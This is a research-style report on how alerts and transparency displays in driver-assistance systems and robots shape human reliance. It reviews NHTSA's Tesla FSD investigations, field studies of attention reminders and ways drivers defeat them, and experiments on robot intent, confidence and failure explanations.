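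Tesla developed such a check, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, when it began to drop radar in 2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA says limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

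Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA "found" that the system fails to warn drivers, but NHTSA's document says only that the available data "raise concerns". Electrek describes the engineering analysis as the step that typically precedes a recall, but it is not a finding of defect, and NHTSA can close the case without a recall.

Nine crashes cannot show how often the warnings work, because an investigation that starts from crashes will mostly find limits that the system missed and overlook the drives in which a warning came in time. If the fleet met 100,000 episodes of dense fog or blinding glare, the sensitive setting from the earlier example would miss 5,000 of them and the strict setting would miss 20,000, yet nine crashes could occur with either setting.

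In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for the thresholds for driver alerts and the counts of hits, misses and false alarms for two versions of the visibility check. It also asks how much time passes between the first sign of an obstruction, the software's recognition of it, the alert and FSD switching off. With these answers, investigators could tell whether the late alerts came from a poor measure of visibility, a strict threshold or a slow response.

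In the letter, NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If many of the alerts are false, a quieter one makes sense because it interrupts people less. But a driver who is looking away is less likely to notice a yellow message than to hear a chime. NHTSA asks what evidence Tesla used, including any tests of drivers' ability to recognise the alert and respond.

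Reducing unnecessary braking involves a similar trade-off, and NHTSA asks whether Tesla's changes to reduce it in poor visibility led to more missed detections. On the day of the letter, the agency closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This suggests that some false positives pose little danger, although the case did not concern warnings.

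Tesla describes FSD as an assistance system that requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. Under SAE's definition of Level 2, the driver must be ready to act without a warning. NHTSA is concerned that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. If so, they may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that they did not need to intervene.

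What drivers have heard about a car can encourage them to trust it when no alert appears. NHTSA asks Tesla to comment on 15 public statements, including a post by Elon Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to worry when the car enters fog without giving an alert. NHTSA also asks for Tesla's assessment of how well customers understand the system's actual limits.

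Tesla's answers to all 24 of these questions were originally due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the design of driver alerts and on reducing false positives. The public may not see the answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asks the agency to withhold marked data on eight incidents, saying their release would reveal how its software works and help competitors. An earlier response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

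## Reminders to watch the road

Attention reminders respond to the driver's hands or eyes. They don't show what the car has detected or why it is braking, so they cannot help anyone understand the car. However, studies of these reminders provide the most direct field evidence on misuse, because researchers filmed drivers in real traffic and recorded what they did before, during and after each alert.

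### Sensors, alerts and lockouts

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no car on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. Cars have to infer attention from behaviour, and each type of sensor can wrongly classify an attentive driver as distracted or a distracted driver as attentive.

| Sensor | What it measures | Possible needless reminder | Inattention it can miss |
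|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | Hands resting lightly on the wheel | A knee or a weight on the wheel |
| Touch | Contact with the wheel | Hands in the lap, eyes on the road | One hand on the wheel, eyes on a phone |
| Camera | Direction of the eyes or head | A long look to the side at a junction | Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere |

Most systems escalate their alerts if the driver does not respond. They start with a mild alert to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. In the Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied, the screen first silently shows a small icon of grey hands on a wheel, a request to apply a slight turning force, and a flashing blue light. After up to 15 seconds, the hands turn red and the car plays a short tone. Two tones follow, then a continuous one while the car slows. The driver then cannot use the automatic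 steering for the rest of the trip, which is called a *lockout*. The car sometimes skips steps, and in three cases it went straight from the silent icon to the slowdown.

### A month with Autopilot

Mueller's team at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. After about 90 minutes of training, each used a Tesla Model 3 from 2020 as their own car for a month. They drove 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 combination of speed control and steering. The data covered 1,233 trips and 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, which monitored steering torque and did not yet use the cabin camera.

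| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a silent reminder (seconds) | 3.45 | 3.08 |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel (seconds) | 2.77 | 2.81 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The rate of silent reminders rose by 26% (p < 0.001), while that of escalated reminders fell by 64% (p = 0.04). Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned to respond more quickly, since silent reminders became significantly shorter. However, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long as before to put a hand back on it. After the reminder ended, they took their hands off again about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

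Around the silent reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. The share they spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating, rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent looking down or over their shoulder. The share they spent looking at the car's screen fell by 8 points, so the time they spent looking at the road probably changed little.

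These percentages cover only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, not whole trips. The researchers could not code where drivers were looking during about a third of the silent reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses. Every driver was new to both the car and Autopilot, and no group drove without reminders, so the study cannot separate the effect of the reminders from the effect of growing familiarity.

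In about half of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to register. This share fell from 80% in week 1 to 43% in week 4. If the same shares apply to all reminders, those given to drivers with both hands off the wheel would have risen from about 53 to about 190 per 1,000 miles. The 26% increase in silent reminders may therefore greatly understate how much drivers' behaviour changed.

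The silent reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because they had to look at the central screen to read it. The share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77% before a reminder to 56% during it, while the share spent looking at the screen rose from 12% to 32%. Their gaze mostly returned to the road afterwards. A tone or a vibration in the wheel would not require drivers to look at the screen.

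Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on afterwards, two of them within two seconds. Mueller and colleagues suggest that some drivers did not see or did not understand the lockout message. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. This shows that the driver with 12 changed their behaviour, but it is weak evidence about drivers in general.

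### What a fixed interval teaches

When reminders always come after the same delay, drivers learn how long they can ignore the road. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people developed an internal sense of when reminders would come after fairly brief use. They also cite a survey in which regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts far more. Drivers therefore have little reason to avoid the first reminders, as long as they avoid a lockout.

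Suppose a car shows a silent reminder after 30 seconds without force on the wheel and plays the first tone 15 seconds later. A driver who has learned this can read a phone for 44 seconds, nudge the wheel, watch the road for 4 seconds and start again. At 100 km/h, the car travels 1.2 kilometres during each stretch of reading. In an hour, the driver would receive 75 silent reminders and hear no tones, while ignoring the road 92% of the time. An engineer who counted only the tones would record no inattention.

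The study's figures show a milder version of this trade-off. Multiplying the rate of each kind of reminder by its average length gives about 16 minutes of alerts per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 17 minutes in week 4. The drivers avoided long lapses but had more short ones. This may still have made them safer, because crash risk generally rises the longer a driver looks away.

Mueller and colleagues see the learning as a reason for stronger safeguards. If drivers adapt to whatever the system allows, they could learn better habits from a stricter one. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting alerts earlier, escalating faster and accounting for each driver's recent behaviour, but acknowledge these ideas need testing.

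In the example, suppose the silent reminder came after 10 seconds and the tone 5 seconds later. The driver could then read for only 14 seconds at a time, or 390 metres at 100 km/h. But if they watched the road for 4 seconds between lapses, they would still be ignoring it 78% of the time. Shorter intervals reduce the length of each lapse far more than the total time spent ignoring the road. To limit the total, the car would have to add up lapses over time. Shorter intervals would also produce more needless reminders for drivers who hold the wheel lightly, unless the car had a better sensor.

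IIHS began rating the safeguards of partial automation systems in 2024 to push carmakers towards designs that reduce disengagement and misuse. It also funded Mueller's analysis, so the case for stronger safeguards comes from an organisation that already promotes them. To test that case, researchers could randomly assign drivers to different reminder intervals, film whole trips and compare how much time each group spends looking away from the road.

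### Escalating alerts in a Volvo

A field trial with another car shows that stronger alerts may do little if the sensor measures the wrong behaviour. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 people who drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system controls speed and steering, and uses a torque sensor to check for hands on the wheel.

Two software updates during the trial divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first update, which kept the automatic steering engaged more continuously. Group C drove after the second update, which made the hands-on-wheel alert change from amber to red and its tones grow more urgent. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, operating the car's screen or eating.

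| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were more distracted with it. Group C, which received the most urgent alerts, was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The alerts may not have caused this, because group C's training had emphasised the benefits of automation, whereas the other groups' training had emphasised its limits. Group C also drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups.

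Some of the percentages are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for a total of 1.0 hours and group B for 0.6 hours. The rise in distraction between the two halves of the trial was statistically significant only for group B, and the plausible range for that rise was very wide, from 1.2 to 15.8 times the original odds.

Drivers rarely took both hands off the wheel, doing so for at most 6.2% of Pilot Assist time, in group A's last two weeks. They could meet the system's requirement with one hand while holding a phone in the other. Group C's drivers held a phone for 9.0% of all their driving time. A torque sensor cannot detect the phone, and a more urgent alert would not change that.

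### Cameras and UN Regulation 171

Cameras can detect a driver who is holding the wheel but looking at a phone. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) explain in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* how this has changed European-style vehicle approval. Systems approved under the older UN Regulation 79 typically checked for hands on the wheel. For new approvals, UN Regulation 171 requires a system that tracks the driver's gaze, or head position when it cannot determine gaze. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road.

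Nkusi and colleagues built a monitoring system for a driving simulator. It warned drivers when they looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a time. It also followed a rule from Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, by warning them when separate glances away added up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period.

The second, cumulative rule triggers a warning once the driver has spent a third of the time looking away. Without it, if a 0.2-second glance at the road were enough to restart the 5-second timer, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance back and repeat this indefinitely. They would be looking away 96% of the time without receiving a warning.

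Each of the 45 participants took five 25-minute drives through a simulated city. They had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach, and the researchers asked them to make the journey as comfortable as possible but reminded them to monitor the car. For 22 of them, the car handled everything until the last drive. The other 23 received five takeover requests in each drive, at places such as difficult junctions. Near the end of the last drive, the car failed to respond to a 10 km/h sign and a construction barrier, and gave no warning.

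Of the 22 drivers who had received no takeover requests, 8 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, including 2 who hit the barrier. Of the 23 who had received requests, 4 came that close, including 1 who hit it. The second group also reacted significantly faster (p = .039). This suggests that regular experience of a system's limits prepares drivers for failures that come without warning. But the researchers ran the two groups as separate studies, and the second group trusted the car less before its first drive, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

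Participants looked away from the road about 20% of the time throughout the five drives, well below the limit of one third. The monitoring may have kept this share steady, but a driver can meet the gaze rules and still react late. Because no group drove without monitoring, we cannot tell from the study how many collisions it prevented. Most participants were young men, and the data are from 2024. Still, the study is a more direct test of misuse than counting reminders.

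### Why drivers get round the checks

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users. Drivers became complacent with Autopilot over time and stopped monitoring it. Some let their minds wander or slept at the wheel, and some hung weights on the steering wheel to drive hands-free. The interviews don't measure how common each kind of misuse is.

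A reminder may help a driver who is daydreaming, but it is less likely to help one who has attached a weight to the steering wheel to defeat it. A sensor that is harder to fool, or the loss of access to the system, is more likely to work with that driver. Reminders can also fail when drivers misunderstand them. Mukherjee and colleagues report that some interviewees misunderstood the hands-on-wheel check.

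Mukherjee and colleagues argue that such misuse results from how carmakers and regulators have set up the driver's job rather than from individual recklessness. One driver in Mueller's study had 12 of the 16 lockouts, which suggests that individuals matter too. But reminders became more frequent among drivers in general, so a carmaker could not solve the problem by dealing only with the worst offenders. Mueller and colleagues also cite evidence that drivers consider it safer to do other things while using partial automation than while driving manually, which would make looking away seem reasonable to them.

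Drivers have also found ways around cameras. According to Digital Trends, some owners reportedly fooled Tesla's cabin camera with plastic doll heads. Tesla has relied mainly on this camera to monitor drivers since 2024. According to the owner's manual, camera monitoring does not activate if something covers the lens, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses apparently asleep at about 100 km/h in British Columbia, with two children in the car.

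### Tesla's 2023 recall

Some of the strongest evidence that weak reminders have real consequences comes from the US regulator, NHTSA. According to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency analysed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient or the other vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

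NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit what Autopilot allowed drivers to do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. The counts show that inattention recurred in the crashes, but they cannot be used to compare the crash rates of Autopilot drivers and others because they come without figures for distance travelled.

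Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023 to update their software. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances, but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes Tesla made to Autopilot. Tesla made the alerts larger and moved them higher on the screen in two models, increased monitoring just after drivers switch Autopilot on, and made the attention requirements stricter for driving off the highway near traffic lights and signs. It also added a one-week suspension for drivers whom the car had forced off Autopilot three or five times, depending on whether the cabin camera was available. The fifth change, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, was meant to make it clearer when the automatic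 steering had stopped.

The lockouts in Mueller's study ended with the trip, a weakness that the suspension addresses. A driver with 12 lockouts in a month would probably have faced at least one suspension under the new rules. But the simpler activation was off by default on cars that received the update, and drivers could turn it on and off at will.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The agency had identified 20 crashes in updated cars, 9 of them frontal collisions. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. Larger text on the screen does little for a driver who is looking at a phone and gets the first alert no sooner than before.

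By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This does not show that the update reduced misuse, and the 20 crashes alone cannot show that it failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the distance driven with Autopilot before and after the update, which would let investigators compare crash rates. It also asked for the number of warnings, strikes and suspensions. The warnings would be harder to interpret, because fewer of them could mean that drivers were watching the road more or that they had learned to nudge the wheel in time.

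### Looser monitoring in FSD v15

FSD v15, the update that introduced Reality View, also changed attention monitoring in two ways, according to the release notes described in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The camera can now monitor more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, which closes part of the gap described in the owner's manual. But monitoring is less strict in the settings for faster driving, called "higher speed driver profiles". The notes do not give the old or new time limits.

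If a car let its driver look away for 5 seconds at 100 km/h, it would travel 139 metres in that time. With an 8-second limit at 120 km/h, it would travel 267 metres. Profiles that combine faster driving with looser monitoring therefore let drivers cover much more road without watching it.

Tesla could argue that a more capable car needs less supervision. It claims that v15 handles safety-critical cases 25 times better. Suppose the old software needed the driver's help 100 times over some distance and drivers failed to give it in 10% of cases, leaving 10 errors uncorrected. With 25 times fewer errors, the new software would need help 4 times. Even if drivers now missed half of these, only 2 would go uncorrected. If strict monitoring kept the miss rate at 10%, the average would fall to 0.4.

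The argument depends on the figure of 25, but the release notes give no method for calculating it. They refer to the "critical intervention rate". If Tesla counts interventions by ordinary drivers, looser monitoring could make this rate look better without any improvement in the car, because drivers who watch the road less also intervene less. To rule this out, Tesla would have to measure errors independently of driver interventions, for example by running both versions on the same recordings.

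Public statements may also loosen drivers' own standards. Digital Trends reports that when someone asked Elon Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state.

### The Fairfield crash

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring both officers inside. According to Digital Trends, the 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. His statement is the main evidence that FSD was in use, and investigators have not independently confirmed it. The California Highway Patrol has not released the car's model or software version, but v15's looser monitoring probably played no part, because early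 users did not receive that version until November.

If the driver's account is correct, investigators could use the car's logs to find out which part of the safeguard failed. The camera may not have been monitoring him, or may not have recognised that he was asleep. In either case, better sensing would help more than louder alerts. If the car gave alerts that did not wake him, investigators would also need to find out why it did not slow down and stop before it reached the patrol car. He may also have fallen asleep only a few seconds before the crash, too late for a system that waits several seconds before its first alert.

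## Feedback from robots to operators and bystanders

People ride inside a car, but they may stand next to a robot, steer it from another building or supervise several at once. Someone standing beside a warehouse robot can see the shelf it has stopped at, but not where it will go next. Someone steering it from afar sees little beyond what its cameras show. The remote assistants in the experiment by Brandt and colleagues watched one car at a time, but a robot supervisor often has to watch several robots. If a supervisor looks at six robots in turn for 5 seconds each, a robot that gets into trouble just after the supervisor looks away goes unwatched for 25 seconds. At 1 metre per second, it travels 25 metres in that time.

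A robot's user can also do things a driver cannot. For example, a person in the same kitchen as a stuck robot can move the cup it failed to grasp, if they know the cup is the problem. Bystanders may have had no training and mainly need to know where the robot is about to move.

### Showing where a robot will move

People often reveal where they are going by looking or gesturing in that direction. Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, point out that drones and other robots without human or animal features may not be able to do this. As VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers* explains, a drone hovering in place may be planning its next move, waiting for something or blocked by an obstacle, and it looks the same in each case.

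Augmented reality can show people a drone's planned path without any change to the drone. Software converts the planned positions into the coordinates of a person's headset and draws a line through them in the person's view. Errors in the conversion shift the line. If the headset's estimate of its own direction is off by 2 degrees, a point 5 metres away appears about 17 centimetres from its true position. The line can also be out of date. If the headset shows a change of plan 0.3 seconds late, a drone flying at 2 metres per second has already moved 60 centimetres.

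Showing people a robot's planned path can save time when they share a space with it. If a worker cannot tell which of two benches a drone is flying to, they may wait 10 seconds for it to arrive before starting work at the other. If they can see the path, they can start at once. If this happens 60 times in a shift, the display saves 10 minutes. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, by Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, proposes showing a robot arm's planned motion in a headset, because a flat screen makes people repeatedly pause their work to check it.

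VRROOM describes Walker's work as a way to make robots feel safer, more efficient and more like part of a team. Ratings of how safe people feel and measurements of time saved do not show whether people rely on the robot at the right times. Anyone can check a planned path within seconds by watching whether the drone follows it, which is an advantage over a saliency map or a spoken reason. However, a bystander who has seen the drone follow its path a hundred times may start to stand just beside the line. If a gust of wind then pushes the drone half a metre sideways, the bystander is in more danger than someone who never saw the line and kept well away. Designers could draw a corridor as wide as the drone's likely error instead of a thin line.

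### Showing how confident a robot is

Remote operators can often switch a robot between autonomy modes, which differ in how much of the driving the robot does. The timing of these switches is a direct measure of when operators rely on the robot, including when they rely on it too much (misuse) or too little (disuse).

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), participants operated a robot in difficult scenarios, and its reliability dropped at different points. These drops affected participants' trust, their ratings of their own performance, and when and how often they switched modes. A regression analysis linked trust more strongly to participants' own actions than to the robot's performance, and trust formed this way is unlikely to be well calibrated.

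In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied how feedback about the robot's confidence affects trust and mode switching during a run. They note that a questionnaire given after the run hides changes during it and may overweight the beginning and the end. For example, suppose an operator's trust is 8 out of 10 for four minutes, falls to 2 for two minutes while the robot fails, and returns to 8 for the last four. The operator's average trust is 6.8, but they may well report 8 afterwards.

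Yanco, one of the researchers, writes in a summary in *Designing Robots for Humans* that the feedback did not change trust, but operators who received it divided control between themselves and the robot better. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload.

Accounts of this research do not fully agree. According to a report on the wider project published by Grantome, a database of research grants, status feedback can improve trust, though the report too mentions the extra workload. It covers several experiments, which may explain the difference. It also says that reducing operators' situation awareness increased their trust in the robot. This may be because operators who see less of the robot's surroundings also see fewer of its mistakes. If so, a poor camera view could encourage misuse while making operators more satisfied.

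Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. This would reduce the workload, particularly for someone who supervises six robots and cannot watch six confidence displays. As with limit warnings in cars, however, the software can miss a failure, and operators may come to assume that the robot is working whenever there is no alert.

### Explaining why a robot has stopped

When a robot has stopped, its user needs to find the fault and fix it. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested which explanations help people without technical training do this. A simulated one-armed Fetch robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The researchers created 30 failures by combining five objects with six causes, such as the object being too far away or hidden behind another.

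Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They watched the robot succeed three times, then saw six failures without any explanation and named the cause and remedy for each. They then judged twelve more failures. For these, one group still got no explanation, and the other four each got a different kind. The table shows shortened versions of the messages for a hidden object.

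| Group | Message |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Action | Could not find the object |
| Action and history | Finished scanning but could not find the object |
| Context | Could not find the object because it is hidden |
| Context and history | Finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden |

The researchers excluded 10 of the 80 participants because they had answered everything correctly before receiving any explanation, which left 13 to 15 people in each group. They measured how much each person improved between the two stages. People whose explanations included the context improved more at naming the cause than those who got no explanation (p = 0.0012) and those who heard only about actions (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing the remedy than the group without explanations (p = 0.007). A user who learns that the object is hidden can move whatever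 is in front of it, but "could not find the object" doesn't suggest a remedy.

The evidence for including the robot's last successful action is weaker. People given this history improved more than people given no explanation, but half of them also received the context, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the history. Das and colleagues recommend including both the context and the history. The combination was especially useful for internal faults, such as a software error, which people cannot see by looking at the robot (p = 0.0018 for naming the cause, compared with no explanation).

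The context messages more or less stated the cause, so naming it was partly a reading test. They did not include the remedy, so the improvement in choosing it is better evidence of understanding. If the robot's software can work out the remedy, the robot could ask for it. Das and colleagues cite Knepper and colleagues, who found that a robot's requests for help succeeded when they specified what people should do.

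In the first experiment, the researchers wrote the messages by hand. For the second, they trained a neural network to write them word by word from data such as the distance to the object and the status of each action. They trained it on 60 simulated runs in the kitchen and tested it on 12 in an office with different objects. On average, versions of the network produced the expected sentence 81.81% of the time. The networks often confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to its neighbours. A user who believes the wrong message may push the milk carton towards the robot when they should be moving the nearby cups away from the carton.

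In the second experiment, which had 41 participants, those who read the network's messages improved more at naming the cause than people without explanations (p = 0.00049). Their improvement at naming the remedy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060), while the improvement with handwritten messages was significant (p = 0.038). Das and colleagues conclude that the network's messages were just as effective as the handwritten ones, because they found no significant difference between the two. But with only 12 to 15 people in each group, they could have missed a considerable difference. They also chose the best of ten trained networks by its results on office runs, the same kind that participants then judged, so the network may do worse in a new building.

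These experiments measured understanding after the robot had detected a problem and stopped. They cannot show whether explanations reduce misuse. Testing that would require a robot that continues with a mistake unless someone objects.

### Approving a robot's plans

Researchers can measure misuse directly when an operator has to approve a robot's plans and some of them are wrong. Much of this research uses a scheme called situation awareness-based agent transparency, which applies Endsley's three levels to the machine. Level 1 shows the operator the machine's current state, goals and plans, level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds its predictions and how uncertain they are. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several studies that used the scheme.

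In one of these, by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They answered questions about the robot's reasoning and next actions better when the display included its predictions than when it showed only its goals and reasons. Adding the robot's uncertainty did not improve their answers further. Trust was also highest when the display showed predictions without uncertainty, although adding uncertainty did not lower it significantly. None of the displays changed participants' workload. Participants did not have to approve the robot's actions, so the results concern understanding and trust.

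In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had college students command a group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan, and the participant decided which to carry out. Each participant worked with three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added its predictions and their uncertainty.

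Showing an agent's reasons for a recommendation can help an operator spot a bad assumption. Suppose the agent recommends a slow boat because it uses less fuel, but the operator has learned that the mission is urgent. If the screen shows only the plan, the operator may assume that the agent has accounted for the urgency. If it also shows that the agent chose the boat to save fuel, the operator can see why the plan is wrong and choose another.

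*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that, with the fullest display, Mercado's participants were most likely to follow the agent when it was right and to reject its recommendation when it was wrong. They also trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, participants who got the richest explanations accepted more wrong advice.

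Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and showed the uncertainty separately from the predictions. Participants again performed best with the most information, but this time they took longer to decide. Helldin and colleagues (2014) studied people who classified targets with the help of an automated system. Information about the sensors' accuracy also made these people more accurate, but it slowed them down and increased their workload.

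### A convoy agent that was wrong a third of the time

Fuller explanations did not help in a similar experiment for the US Army. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people guide a simulated convoy of three vehicles, one crewed, one driverless and one flying. In each of three missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested six detours, of which four were right and two were wrong. Participants could accept each detour or keep to the original route.

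Participants had enough information to notice a wrong suggestion. A map marked possible dangers on the original route, such as fog or heavy traffic, and a commander sent messages saying whether each danger was still present. If the commander had reported that the fog was gone, the participant should have rejected a detour around it. But participants also had to watch the vehicles' cameras for threats and answer the commander's questions, and many of the messages were for other units.

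Each participant saw one of three versions of RoboLeader's suggestions. The shortest gave only the detour. The second added a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and the third also gave the age of the information, such as "1 hour". The table shows averages over the three missions.

| | Detour only | With reason | With reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
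| Overreliance rate | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Route score (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |
| Usability (8 to 56) | 46.75 | 40.75 | 45.75 |

Giving a reason reduced the overreliance rate by almost two thirds (p = .001), while participants rejected hardly any more of the correct suggestions. Adding the age of the information more than doubled that lower rate (p = .016). With this fullest explanation, the average rate was only slightly lower than with no reason at all, and participants differed so widely that the gap could easily be due to chance.

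Much of this would not have been apparent from the route score alone. The score counts all 18 decisions, and a participant who accepted every suggestion would have scored 12. Participants who saw the third version accepted more than twice as many errors as those who saw the second, but the difference in their route scores was not significant.

Ratings would have misled a designer even more. The participants who relied on RoboLeader most appropriately found it significantly less usable than either of the other groups did, and they trusted it significantly less than the group that also saw the age of the information. They may have trusted it less because they noticed more of its mistakes. The version with the best usability rating gave no reason and had the highest overreliance rate.

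Participants' awareness of their surroundings did not match their reliance either. Those who saw only the reason scored an average of 0.10 on questions about nearby objects and people, compared with 3.85 for those who also saw the reason's age (p = .019). Wrong answers could make these scores negative. An operator can therefore notice less of what is on the cameras and still be better at catching the agent's errors, because the two tasks require different information.

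Performance also varied within the group that saw the age of the information, which the averages don't show. Half of the 12 participants who got all 18 decisions right were in this group, but others in it accepted most of the wrong detours.

Participants may have been more willing to accept errors because the researchers told them in the instructions that the suggested detour was at least as safe as the original route. Anyone who believed this could reasonably have accepted every detour, since a needless one would not endanger the convoy. The experiment would have tested misuse more strictly if some detours had led into danger. Still, the instructions do not explain why the three groups differed, because every group received the same ones.

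When a participant accepts a wrong suggestion, the acceptance alone also does not show whether they failed to check it or checked it and misread the evidence. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* uses eye movements to try to distinguish the two. The distinction matters for design because a louder prompt to check would not help someone who had checked and misunderstood.

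In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also showed participants information about the detour. With this information, RoboLeader's reasons had little overall effect on complacency. When reasons were available, people whose questionnaire answers suggested a low tendency towards complacency did better than those with a high tendency, but without reasons the two groups accepted similar numbers of errors. Operators who already know both routes may need the agent's reasons less, and the extra text may distract some of them.

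### Why the two results differ

The fullest explanation led to the best decisions in Mercado's experiment with vehicle plans, but it brought complacency back in Wright's convoy experiment. The two experiments also differed in ways other than the amount of explanation.

| | Vehicle plans | Convoy, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choose between two plans | Accept a detour or keep the route |
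| Added in the fullest version | Predictions and their uncertainty | Age of the information |
| Versions each person saw | All three | One |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | Fewest with the fullest version | More than with the reason alone |

The most likely explanation is that the added information was easier to use in Mercado's experiment. Predictions about how a plan will turn out are directly relevant to choosing it. The age of a report is harder to interpret. If RoboLeader's report of fog is an hour old, the fog may or may not have cleared, so the participant has to compare the report with the commander's latest message and decide which to believe. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* also attributes its result to the ambiguity of the time stamp and suggests that a high level of detail might have different effects if the information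 were clearer.

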